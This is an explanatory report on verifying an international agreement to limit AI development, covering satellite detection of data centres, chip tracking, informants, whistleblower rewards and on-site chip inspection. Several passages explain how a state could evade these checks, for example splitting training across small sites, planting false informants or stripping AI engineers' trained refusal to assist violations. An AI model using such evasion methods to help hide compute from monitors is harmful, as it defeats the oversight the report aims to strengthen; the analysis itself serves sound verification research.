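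Ordinary satellite cameras record sunlight, so they cannot see through cloud or at night. Radar satellites can do both, because they send out their own radio pulses and record the echoes. Infrared cameras detect heat, and nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so an infrared picture might reveal whether a building is in use. The company SatVu launched an infrared satellite in March 2026 with pixels as small as 3.5 metres across. A hall of 2,000 square metres, enough for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, would cover about 160 of these pixels, compared with 8,000 in a good optical picture. The Federation of American Scientists recommends research on both infrared and radar, whose value for monitoring data centres is still mostly unproven.

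Electricity records can also point to a data centre, because it draws a high and nearly constant load, while offices and shops use much less power at night. But smelters, cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady loads. A foreign monitor would also need the electricity company to share its records, whereas it could collect satellite images without anyone's permission. An operator could keep its power use out of the company's records by generating electricity on site, but the generators might then be visible from above.

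### Two sites seen from above

The Federation's study follows two sites. One is a data centre that the company Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. Khazna announced in October 2024 that work had begun. A free European satellite image with 10-metre pixels, taken the day before the announcement, showed disturbed ground inside a new perimeter, so the announcement was accurate.

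In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete. A picture from 18 days earlier showed bare ground where part of the building would stand, and the frame was only nearing completion in August. The company may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", but it also pushed back its opening, which it had first promised by the third quarter of 2025, and now expected to finish an initial phase in December 2026.

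The other site is Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, which holds about 200,000 AI chips. The local electricity company had published a planned capacity of 150 megawatts for one substation. A newer substation looked about the same size in the pictures, so the analyst inferred that it could supply the same amount, which matched the company's announcements. Epoch AI's method of counting cooling equipment gave a less precise estimate of 200 to 500 megawatts for a site with a published capacity of 300 megawatts. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, that range corresponds to about 150,000 to 380,000 H100s. Such an estimate can show that a site is huge but cannot reveal a few thousand extra chips.

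Pictures exposed a broken rule at Colossus. The study reports that xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from an aeroplane in the spring of 2025 showed 35. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite picture from October showed 12. The rule limited the number of large outdoor objects, as with missile silos in the Cold War, so anyone with a picture could check it by counting.

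No picture showed the chips, their type or what they were computing. Analysts can count fans but cannot tell how fast they turn, and some Amazon buildings show no clear cooling equipment. A substation may also serve a neighbouring factory. More importantly for verification, the analyst already knew where both sites were, and the study considers only sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. It concludes that optical pictures are poorly suited to finding unknown data centres. The two cases are good evidence that satellite pictures can be used to check a declaration, but they did not test a search for an undeclared facility.

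### How small a site can satellites find?

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, which they equate with 10,000 H100-equivalents. (At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, 10 megawatts would power only about 7,700.) They base the estimate on a program for recognising data centres that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. In his sample, the program recognised every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts).

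The limit of 10 megawatts is a judgement based on those measurements. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so it would fit a limit of 4 megawatts just as well. There were also only four misses, and a program that could find half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The detection rate also leaves out false alarms, which matter when a monitor searches a whole country. If a program wrongly flagged one in a thousand large buildings as a data centre, a country with 500,000 such buildings would give the monitor 500 false leads. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

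One argument for the limit is based on cooling. Engineering guides say that large cooling towers are worth their cost only above 5 to 10 megawatts. In a US government survey of commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square metres had a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A 10-megawatt data hall needs only about 2,000 square metres, so a row of tall towers beside it would look odd. This is a sensible reason to expect detection, but an analyst would have to recognise the unusual size of the towers, because the United States has millions of smaller commercial buildings and 3% of them is tens of thousands.

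A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents lacks even that feature. Manufacturers' standard 1-megawatt designs use air-cooled chillers, which are long metal boxes also found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container, with the same kind of air conditioning as 43% of American commercial buildings.

Power use becomes less distinctive in the same way. In 2023, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated with 70% confidence that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide drew more than 10 megawatts. They also estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 drew more than 0.1 megawatts, but gave no figure for 1 megawatt. Koopmanschap and Barten infer that between 1,325 and 30,000 drew more than 1 megawatt, but the lower end should be 335, because there may be only that many above 10 megawatts. Both ranges are too wide to establish how many buildings a monitor would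 have to check.

| H100-equivalents | Assessment by Koopmanschap and Barten | What researchers measured | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to hide | Power and cooling at known large sites | How well a determined state could hide one |
| 10,000 | Mostly detectable if nobody hides it | Clymer's program found every site above 10 MW in its sample | The exact limit, and the effect of hiding |
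| 1,000 | Hard to tell from other buildings | The program missed all four sites of 0.5 to 3.2 MW | Whether better pictures or analysts would help |
| 100 | No distinctive outward sign | How many US buildings have similar air conditioning | Whether any other sign exists |

### Hiding on purpose

These estimates assume that the owner has not tried to hide the site. If the owner has, Koopmanschap and Barten think monitors could not rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody has tested this publicly, for example by asking one team to disguise a data centre and another to find it.

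The cost of hiding a data centre depends mostly on how much equipment the operator must disguise or explain. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion. They would need about 130 megawatts of electricity and matching cooling, and satellites would pass overhead during the long construction period. A state could afford this, but it would need a convincing cover story for such a large project. 10,000 chips would cost about $300 million and need 13 megawatts. Many factories already use that much power, so a suitable industrial site might need few visible changes. 1,000 chips would cost roughly $30 million, and secrecy would add little to that because there is hardly anything unusual to disguise.

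Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million H100-equivalents to remain untraced, which limits the size of the largest hidden cluster. That is a loose limit, because a million H100s could reach the Scher draft's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about 40 minutes. But they would draw 1.3 gigawatts, and a site that big would be very hard to hide. Their owner would have to spread them over about 130 sites to keep each one below 10 megawatts. Chip counts and satellite pictures are therefore more useful together, because they limit both the total number of hidden chips and how many can be in one place.

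However, the figure of a million covers only chips without a known owner. A company that openly bought 500,000 chips could still put some of them in a secret building. Epoch AI has linked less than half of the world's AI compute to particular sites. The limit would hold only after inspectors had also located the known owners' chips.

Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* notes that the variety of satellites has made military activity above ground harder to conceal, but that going underground can obscure it. A large underground data centre would still require digging, and its power and heat would have to pass through the surface. Ground sensors can sometimes detect vibration from its cooling machinery. Because someone has to place the sensors nearby, they are useful for confirming a suspicion but not for searching a country. If a monitor finds such a site, its owner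 will struggle to explain why an ordinary business needed to be underground.

AI chips may be harder to detect in an ordinary-looking data centre, because non-AI work could explain every visible feature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, cites a 2024 estimate that more than 80% of the electricity used by data centres went to such work. A monitor could correctly identify a building as a data centre and still be unable to see from outside that one hall held AI chips.

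There may be too many buildings for inspectors to look inside them all. If a country had 200 data centres above 10 megawatts and allowed 20 short-notice visits a year, the number the INF Treaty allowed at first, inspectors would need ten years to see each one once. Some of those buildings would also run secret government networks, so the host would have a genuine reason to refuse entry. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, though they would also monitor construction.

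### Smaller clusters each year

Better training methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about 3 each year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the arithmetic chips can do per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 each year. If both trends continue, the electricity needed to reach the same ability falls by a factor of about 4.8 (3 × 1.6) each year.

Suppose that training a dangerous model today takes 100,000 H100s for 90 days. The power needed to train an equally capable model in the same time would fall as follows:

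| Years from now | Better methods, same chips | Better methods and new chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 MW | 130 MW |
| 1 | 43 MW | 27 MW |
| 2 | 14 MW | 5.6 MW |
| 3 | 4.8 MW | 1.2 MW |

The project would drop below the 10-megawatt limit after about 20 months with new chips, or about 28 months with the original H100s. The Scher draft's restrictions on research could slow this, and the limit could fall as monitors improve. But to keep up with a cheat who had new chips, monitors would need to find sites less than a quarter the size of those they could find the year before.

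Hardware improvements are increasing the amount of compute a data centre can run on each megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska had 199,000 H100-equivalents in September 2026, with 237 megawatts of power for its computers. It projects 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. Ten megawatts supplies about 8,400 H100-equivalents at the 2026 ratio and would supply about 23,000 at the projected ratio. If satellites could find only the same buildings as before, the ones they missed could therefore hold almost three times as much compute.

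A developer can also split one training run among several sites. Each site works on a different part of the training text and regularly sends the others the changes it would make to the model's weights. Google trained its Gemini models across more than one data centre, linked by fast private connections. Newer methods let sites exchange updates less often, so slower connections are enough. Scher and Thiergart describe a run on 100,000 H100s split among 20 sites of 5,000. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. They argue that a government determined to cheat could easily pay a hypothetical 30% more to split the run.

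Splitting also gives monitors more chances to find a site. If they had an independent 5% chance of finding each of the 20 sites, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one. To keep the overall risk below 20%, the cheat would have to reduce the chance to about 1% per site. Under the Scher draft, finding one undeclared site with 5,000 chips would be enough to establish a violation.

That advantage disappears if every site is below the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, later found that it had underestimated this threat. The draft forbids small groups of chips from training a model together, but if inspectors found one group, its owner could deny that it was part of a larger network. The draft relied partly on slow internet connections to make such a network impractical.

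MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes adding a memory limit to the original limit on the computing power of an unregistered group of chips. The memory limit would be 1,280 gigabytes, the amount on 16 H100s. An older Nvidia A100 can have as much memory as an H100 but only about a third of the computing power, so the original limit allows about 50 A100s in one place and the memory limit would allow 16. MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many groups. These estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to networks much larger than anyone has built.

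Satellites would be almost useless against such a network, since each group could fit in an ordinary room. MIRI expects that a cheater would need tens of thousands of locations, each visited by technicians, and relies on missing chips, informants and inspections to expose the operation. It thinks the operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret. That seems reasonable for that many locations, but better training methods would reduce the number needed too.

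### Cutting off the supply of new chips

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that monitors could eventually stop searching. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, the only hidden chips would be those hidden before the agreement began. That stock would shrink as chips broke, because the owner could not replace them. For now, the plants that make advanced AI chips are too large and complicated to build in secret.

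The size of the original hidden stock would then be decisive. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. The forecasting group estimates that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, describing the same plan, report that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. Both figures come from one source, so they do not confirm each other. If 1.5% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's count went untraced, about 300,000 would remain hidden, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over two hours.

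Under Plan A this might be tolerable, because monitored projects would keep getting new chips and better models, and a secret project would fall steadily further behind. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The Scher draft lacks this protection because it stops legal projects from advancing.

Under that draft, even a shrinking stock of hidden chips could become more dangerous. Suppose 10% of the chips fail each year while training methods improve threefold. The amount of useful training the remaining chips can do would then grow 2.7 times a year (0.9 × 3), or about 20 times over three years. If the owner could instead keep buying the latest chips and run them on the same amount of electricity, it would grow 4.8 times a year, or about 110 times over three years. Controlling new chips would therefore slow a secret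 project considerably, but its capacity would fall only if the agreement also held improvements in training methods below about 11% a year.

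## Intelligence from intercepts, defectors, whistleblowers and interviews

A cluster too small for satellites to find still needs people to build, supply and use it, and any of them could reveal it. Research into better training methods leaves even fewer physical traces. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. The draft agreement, whose lead author is also Scher, would leave a cluster of that size unregistered. Monitors would have to learn about such work from the people doing it, or from their messages and files.

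### What spies and intercepts could find

| Source | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepted calls and messages | Orders to start a run, chip purchases, recruitment | Staged or AI-generated conversations |
| Secret access to computers | Training code, logs, internal plans | Files planted for the intruder to find |
| Recruited agents | Who runs the project and what its leaders intend | Invented reports, or an agent who works for the other side |
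| Defectors | How a programme grew and how it is organised | Exaggeration in return for money or asylum |
| Reports from staff | False declarations, tampering with monitoring equipment | Mistakes, grudges, claims made for a reward |
| Formal interviews | Contradictions between employees' accounts | Rehearsed answers |

Intercepts are useful even when the monitor cannot read them. Encryption hides a message's content, but often not its sender, timing or length. If a training run is split between sites, an agency monitoring the cables might notice regular updates passing between them. Backups and ordinary business traffic could look similar, so this pattern would be little more than a reason to investigate further.

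AI may make intercepts less trustworthy. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer now at RAND, imagines a country that generates ten fake phone calls for every real one of intelligence value. A listener might not be able to tell them apart, but an agent inside the country who knew that a certain call had taken place could identify it, even without knowing what was said. Mulligan therefore expects human sources to become more valuable. The argument is sound if the agent is genuine, but a government able to fake thousands of calls could also send someone to vouch for them.

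Breaking into a developer's computers could produce the most direct evidence, such as the training code or a log of the run, but that evidence would also be the hardest to use. The developer could not tell whether the intruder was checking compliance or stealing the model. Other governments would struggle to tell whether the logs came from the data centre or from the accuser's own machines. The draft by Scher and colleagues repeats the Cold War promise not to interfere with national technical means. The governments that first made that promise had satellites and radio receivers in mind, so the parties to a new agreement would probably argue about whether it protects hackers.

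Baker and colleagues would leave spying to national agencies, because an international body with its own spies would be a new risk to every member. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from its members' intelligence services. Countries with weak services could rely on the United States and China to expose each other's violations. Both would have a strong motive to look for violations, but also to exaggerate them.

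An agent inside the project could explain its leaders' intentions, which photographs can't show. Mulligan suggests that many people in AI are uneasy about their work, and that some would respond better to an appeal about its dangers than to one about beating a rival country. Meeting potential agents is getting harder because security services can use AI to search camera footage for an intelligence officer's past movements and the people he passed. Governments with the most thorough surveillance are also likely to be the best at hiding a project, so monitors may have the fewest human sources in the countries where they most need them.

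### The defectors from Biopreparat

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a biological institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France. He described Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that was developing germ weapons on a scale Western agencies had not suspected. Those agencies had distrusted the Soviet Union at least since the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk, but the institutes looked like ordinary laboratories in overhead images, and the agencies had not learned from intercepts how the institutes were connected.

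Pasechnik's account was useful because other people could test it. His senior post had put him in a position to know, and he could name institutes and say what went on in them. The equipment that British and American visitors saw in 1991 fitted his description better than it fitted their hosts' explanations. Ken Alibek, the deputy director who had helped to stage those visits and had outranked Pasechnik, left for the United States in 1992 and described the programme too.

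The case also shows how long a large program can stay secret. Biopreparat was founded in the early 1970s and by most estimates employed tens of thousands of people, yet about fifteen years passed before a senior insider defected and disclosed what he knew. Most employees knew only their own part of the work, few could travel abroad, and anyone who defected left relatives behind.

### One man, almost a hundred reports

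"Curveball" was the code name of an Iraqi defector, a chemical engineer handled by Germany's intelligence service. He claimed that Iraq had built a fleet of mobile laboratories to make biological weapons out of inspectors' sight. UN inspectors had left Iraq in 1998, and Western agencies badly wanted new sources. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, the Germans passed his information to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The DIA sent out almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. In October 2002 the American agencies' joint assessment stated that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile facilities, according to a presidential commission's *Case Study* of Iraq.

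The hundred reports all relayed one man's story, and a second fabricator seemed to confirm it. Representatives of the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted Saddam Hussein overthrown, introduced him to the DIA. According to the commission's text, reprinted by the website 911plus, he provided one report that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories. Soon after his first debriefing in February 2002, the CIA and an allied service judged that he was making things up, and the DIA issued a warning.

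Nobody withdrew the report itself. *The Intelligence Value of the Iraqi National Congress* (Orton, 2019) describes how both agencies forgot the warning and used the material again that summer and in the October assessment. The informant then became one of four human sources behind the passage on mobile laboratories in Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003. Curveball was the most important of the four. The audience heard that there were four sources but had no way of knowing that one already had a warning on his file.

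The agencies skipped several ordinary checks. In its findings, also on 911plus, the commission calls it a major failure that the DIA did not even try to validate Curveball's reporting, and faults analysts for discounting early signs of trouble. The National Security Archive reports that the German service refused to certify his information or let the CIA read the original transcripts. The only American who had met him, a DIA official, came away with doubts.

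The Los Angeles Times investigation *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* reported that, according to five senior German intelligence officials, Curveball never claimed to have made germ weapons or to have seen anyone else make them. Reading the transcripts might have been enough to keep his claims from being exaggerated. The investigation also found that UN inspectors had gathered evidence against his account shortly before the war and that the White House ignored it.

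American contractors tested one part of the informant's story by building a version of the laboratory he had described. They concluded that "it works", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?*. This showed that the design was feasible but didn't make it any more likely that Iraq had built such a laboratory. Similarly, an engineer might confirm that a secret AI cluster would work as an informant described it, but that wouldn't make the cluster any more likely to exist.

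The CIA did not question Curveball until March 2004, a year after the invasion. A DIA document published by the National Security Archive gives the reasons for concluding that he was a fabricator. Iraqi scientists who he said knew about mobile laboratories denied it, his descriptions did not match the layout of the sites, and he behaved as if he was not telling the whole truth. Inspectors had been back in Iraq since November 2002, so they could have checked at least the layouts before the war.

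By then, powerful people were defending the claim. The day before Powell's speech, a CIA official wrote in an email that the war would happen, but suggested "a sentence or two of warning" if a colleague honestly had reservations. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector's Unreliability* found no evidence that anyone gave the warning. The agency did not admit its mistake until May 2004. Drogin recounts how Jerry Watson, the CIA officer who realised that Curveball had invented everything, ruined his career trying to get the agency to admit the truth.

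Pasechnik's story must have sounded at least as far-fetched as Curveball's at first. An agency that dismissed every dramatic defector would have rejected Pasechnik's true account along with Curveball's false one. In 1991 the visitors went to check Pasechnik's account, while in 2003 inspectors were already in Iraq and the American government disregarded what they found.

### Rewards and protection for whistleblowers

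Three of the six layers that Baker and colleagues propose depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. All three are relatively cheap and could start before any new monitoring technology exists. Each could expose a false declaration, a hidden run on declared chips or an undeclared site. They would also help protect the technical layers, because tampering with those also requires people. One interviewee with experience of chip manufacturing said that a change to an existing design would normally need approval from several levels and become known to many employees. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective the three layers would be, since a violator could choose a few loyal accomplices.

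Someone who works under video surveillance on a company computer cannot safely report a violation over the internet, even with encryption. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that employers regularly send relevant staff to a nearby building that the inspectors have secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a long visit would not give anyone away. Inside, employees could use a computer whose screen neither side's minders could see to read what their employer had declared about their work and tell the inspectors whether it was true. An employee who knew nothing of a secret training run might still notice that the declared number of chips was wrong.

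An employer could send impostors, or leave out the people who know most. Inspectors could check the visitors against publication records and test whether they had the knowledge their jobs require. The two sides would also agree in advance what an employee may disclose, so that the visits were not used to steal code.

The Scher draft would forbid retaliation and cancel any secrecy contract that stopped an employee from reporting a violation. Member states would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum and safe-conduct travel documents, and revealing a protected identity would violate the agreement. Including families removes one of the strongest reasons for silence, but only if they can leave the country, and a government willing to run a secret project would probably also be willing to stop them.

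For rewards, Scher points to the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records more than $60 million in awards to 48 people that year.

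A government caught training a banned model might never pay a fine, so an AI programme could not rely on fines to fund its rewards. The member states would have to put up the money beforehand. They would also have to decide how much to offer, and a reward large enough to persuade an engineer to leave home for good would also tempt others to invent a secret project. Baker and colleagues would reduce that temptation by paying only for independently confirmed claims.

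Scher's paper ranks whistleblowers first among eight measures against covert projects, based on an informal judgement of benefits and drawbacks. The other measures include search warrants approved by an international judge, public orders from leaders that staff report violations even by a superior, and sting operations, in which officers pose as the organisers of a secret project to see who would join. Stings could easily backfire between rival powers. If China's security service found a fake American project recruiting Chinese researchers, it might reasonably think the project was real.

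### Interviews and lie detectors

Interviews can draw information from employees who would not come forward as whistleblowers. Inspectors could ask several employees separately how their team spent the month and which chips it used, then compare the answers with each other and with the employer's declaration. Employees who are hiding a violation together can rehearse a story, but it is hard to rehearse every detail. However, an honest employee who knows only one part of a project will pass easily and reveal nothing.

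Under the Scher draft, American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to work on restricted research and keep track of where they were employed. The Scher draft estimates that leading AI companies have around 5,000 researchers, based on about 2,700 names on six companies' papers and an allowance for companies that don't publish such lists. Interviewing 5,000 people for two hours each would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time interviewers for a year, before counting preparation and interpreters. This would cost very little compared with the data centres.

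Deciding who else should attend the interview is a harder problem. The draft would let the researcher's home state oversee it, to guard against threats or recruitment attempts. Those dangers are real, but few people would reveal a state secret in front of their own government. The private visits that Baker and colleagues propose would suit the interviewee better, though the host government would like them less. A camera recording that neither side could open alone might be a compromise, if employees trusted it.

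Polygraphs might help interviewers get past rehearsed answers, but Scher, citing a 2003 review by the US National Research Council, notes that scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. A polygraph records signs of stress, such as pulse, breathing and sweating, while a person answers questions. The CIA and the National Security Agency require the test for all their staff.

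Newer systems use AI to read faces. Mulligan cites one that told liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory, and expects it to do worse in the field. Suppose it kept that accuracy for liars and honest people alike, and that ten of the 5,000 researchers worked on a secret project. The system would flag nearly all ten and about 100 honest researchers, so only about one in eleven of those flagged would be lying. Scher argues that even weak signals could help investigators decide where to look next. That is fair if a flag leads only to more questions. He proposes sponsoring research to improve lie detection. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend it because governments could abuse the technology.

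### How false informants could wreck a programme

A reporting channel can fill up with noise even when no hostile government is flooding it. Two people sent about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 whistleblower tips that the SEC received in fiscal 2025. The year before, according to the SEC, two people sent more than 14,000 out of 24,000. The SEC can bar someone who makes three frivolous claims for an award, but an inspectorate that accepts anonymous reports may not know whom to bar.

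A hypothetical inspectorate receives 200 tips a year, one of them true, and can investigate 50. If it chooses at random, it has a 25% chance of investigating the true one. If a government adds 800 false tips, that chance falls to 5%. Suppose the inspectorate first checks whether each informant could have known what they claim, and that this removes 90% of the false tips but has a 20% chance of removing the true one. About 100 false tips remain, and the chance of investigating the true one rises to about 40%. The screening would be well worth doing, even though it would sometimes turn away a real witness.

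AI makes informants harder to screen. Mulligan describes how an informant could give a language model the names of colleagues, an organisation chart and his own past reports, and get a plausible new story before each meeting. The same tools can produce supporting photographs and documents. A person with the right job title but no real access could keep up the deception for years, which used to take unusual talent.

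Inspectors could ask a source for details that an outsider could not invent and that they could verify themselves, such as the serial numbers of a few chips or the date of a power failure. This would catch most fabricators but not a dangle, a false volunteer sent by the other side, because the government that sent him could give him real serial numbers. To detect a dangle, inspectors need evidence that the government does not control, such as a foreign supplier's sales records or a satellite picture from the day in question.

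A dangle, a false source planted by a government, could do more damage by being exposed than by being believed. A government might send an "engineer" to accuse an innocent company, wait for the inspectorate to announce its suspicions, and then let journalists into the building to see that the accusation was false. The inspectorate would then be afraid to act on the next whistleblower's claims, and the public would not take them seriously. Leaked disagreements among chemical weapons inspectors about their Douma investigation did similar harm, though the dissenters were real inspectors.

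Keeping an allegation confidential until independent evidence supports it would deny a dangle this opportunity, protect a real source, and make a false claim easier to drop before any leader's reputation depended on it. But a month of checking would use up a third of the 90 days that 320 H100s need to reach the draft's ban threshold, so the inspectorate would need a deadline for deciding whether to act.

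The Curveball affair suggests two simpler precautions. Every report could carry a permanent code number for its original source, so readers could tell when a hundred reports came from one person without learning who it was. When investigators discredited a source, the inspectorate would withdraw every assessment that cited that number, instead of adding a warning to a file.

Even a well-checked tip might not lead to a challenge inspection under the Scher draft. Such an inspection would need the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block one on its own territory.

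### How many people would have to keep quiet

Author lists give a rough idea of how many people it takes to build a frontier model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, with between 85 and 712 "core" contributors per model. Chinese teams seem to be smaller. Scher and colleagues counted 199 authors for DeepSeek-V3, the base model for DeepSeek-R1, so a couple of hundred people can carry out a training run well above the draft's ban threshold. David Luan, who headed an Amazon research laboratory, estimated that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget to develop a frontier model.

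Each company decides whom to list, and the lists leave out many people who could expose an undeclared site, including builders, guards, technicians, accountants and chip suppliers. Most of them would know that a building existed, but not what its chips were computing.

The chance that someone talks depends on how many people know and how willing each is to speak. If each of N people independently has a probability p of exposing the project in a given year, the chance of exposure within T years is

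1 − (1 − p)^(N × T).

The table gives the result for a two-year project. The probabilities in the column headings are invented, because nobody has measured them for AI.

| People who know | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 200 | 4% | 33% | 98% |
| 50 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |

Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, suggests that insiders may expose a secret project very rarely. If 30,000 people worked there for 15 years before Pasechnik left, the rate was about one senior defector per 450,000 person-years. At that rate, a project with 500 people would have a 0.2% chance of exposure in two years. That estimate is probably too low for AI, since Soviet employees had no reward, no safe channel and little chance to travel, and many didn't know what their work was for. Still, a large workforce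 alone is weak evidence that someone will expose a hidden project. For verifiers to rely on insiders, rewards, asylum and private visits would have to make people far more willing to talk than Soviet scientists were.

AI systems that do the research could remove many of these witnesses. Scher expects AI systems to perform a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project, which now needs both experts and chips, might then need only chips. If each person had a one in 1,000 chance of exposing the project each year, cutting the team from 200 people to 20 would lower the chance of exposure over two years from 33% to 4%. Each remaining person would have to be about ten times as likely to talk to restore the original risk, but leaders would surely keep the 20 they trusted most.

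Baker and colleagues expect leaders, construction workers and maintenance staff to remain after the human engineers are gone. They also raise the idea of requiring developers to train AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A violator could remove that training, but whoever did so would be one more person who knew about the violation. This protection would be weaker if an AI system could remove the training, or if the project started from a model that never had it.

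Automating AI research would change which human sources matter most. The number of researchers could shrink to almost nothing, while the number of people who deliver chips, connect power and replace broken servers would still grow with the size of the cluster. A technician's report of an undeclared hall could therefore remain valuable long after there were no engineers left to recruit as sources. Technicians would be less help in detecting a banned run inside a declared data centre, because they would see only the machines they expected.

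## Inspecting declared data centres and checking what their chips did

Take again a country that declares one data centre with 100,000 H100s and says the chips run existing models for customers. The technicians there see only the machines they expect, so inspectors would need their own evidence. They would first check that the declared chips are present and that the building holds no others, and then try to find out what the chips had computed, which would be harder.

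### Counting the chips and checking the building

Before the visit, the operator hands over floor plans, a wiring plan and a list with the serial number and position of every chip. Escorts from the host country stay with the inspectors throughout, as they have in nuclear arms control for decades. At eight chips per server, the site has 12,500 servers, too many to open, so the inspectors check a random sample of about 930 chips. If 320 chips were missing, a sample of that size would probably reveal it.

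Serial numbers are easy to copy onto an empty case, and American prosecutors say smugglers have already set up dummy servers for auditors to find. The inspectors therefore also test the sampled chips. A modern AI chip contains a secret key from the factory, which it can use to sign a random number the inspectors have just chosen. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes this as an existing way to show that a chip is a genuine Nvidia product. The inspectors can also time a standard calculation, which a dummy could not complete. If the country has other declared sites, they count the chips there on the same day so that nobody can move servers from one count to the next.

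A correct count in the declared halls cannot reveal a hall that is missing from the plans. To look for one, inspectors compare the building's outside measurements with the rooms on the drawings, then trace the power cables and cooling pipes from where they enter. Nuclear inspectors check a plant's design in a similar way, preferably during construction, when the walls are still open.

Inspectors can use electricity meters to detect large hidden rooms of chips, but not small ones. The declared chips need about 130 megawatts. A good commercial meter has an error of 0.2% to 0.5%, which is 0.26 to 0.65 megawatts at this site. A hidden room with 5,000 H100s would draw 6.5 megawatts, well above the meter's error. The 320 chips that could break the Scher draft's ban in 90 days would draw about 0.4 megawatts, which the inspectors could not distinguish from meter error.

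Before they leave, the inspectors put seals on the server cabinets and cameras at the doors and loading bays. Someone could still open a cabinet, but that would visibly break the seal, which is hard to replace with a copy. The host can keep screens and papers out of the cameras' view, as a chemical plant can under managed access.

Repairs complicate this arrangement. If 10% of the chips fail each year, technicians remove about 27 a day. Unless someone examines the removed chips, the operator could remove 320 working ones in 12 days by calling them scrap. Each repair therefore needs its own entry listing the serial numbers of the old and new chips.

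### Three layers of technical evidence

The inspectors know roughly which chips are in the building, but they don't yet know whether the operator is complying with the limits, because the same chips do both training and inference. Baker and colleagues describe three technical layers that could provide this information.

| Layer | What it could establish | What inspectors must trust | How false evidence could enter | Readiness in late 2026 |
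|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records made by the chip | Which code and data produced a result | The chip, its maker and its secret key | Someone obtains the key or exploits a flaw in the chip | Commercial features exist, but attackers have broken similar ones |
| Network taps | Whether the data moving between machines fit the declared work | The tap, and that no cable avoids it | Hidden messages, decoy traffic or an untapped connection | Designs on paper |
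| Power sensors with re-execution | Whether declared work took place and accounts for the chips' activity | The sensors, the reference measurements and a jointly secured cluster | Invented training records or contaminated reference measurements | Tests on single chips and in simulation |

### Records made by the chip

Chip-made records would be the most direct evidence, because the other two layers infer a chip's activity from outside. These records depend on secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could record which program ran on which data, and the chip could sign the record with its secret key. The operator could not leave out a job it wanted to hide if it could not switch the software off.

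Some of the technology for these checks already exists. Nvidia, Google, Huawei and Graphcore have built or announced versions of confidential computing, which runs a program in a protected part of the chip and certifies which program ran. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run safety tests without exposing either side's secrets. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report from a meeting on verification, current methods could also prove which version of a model is running.

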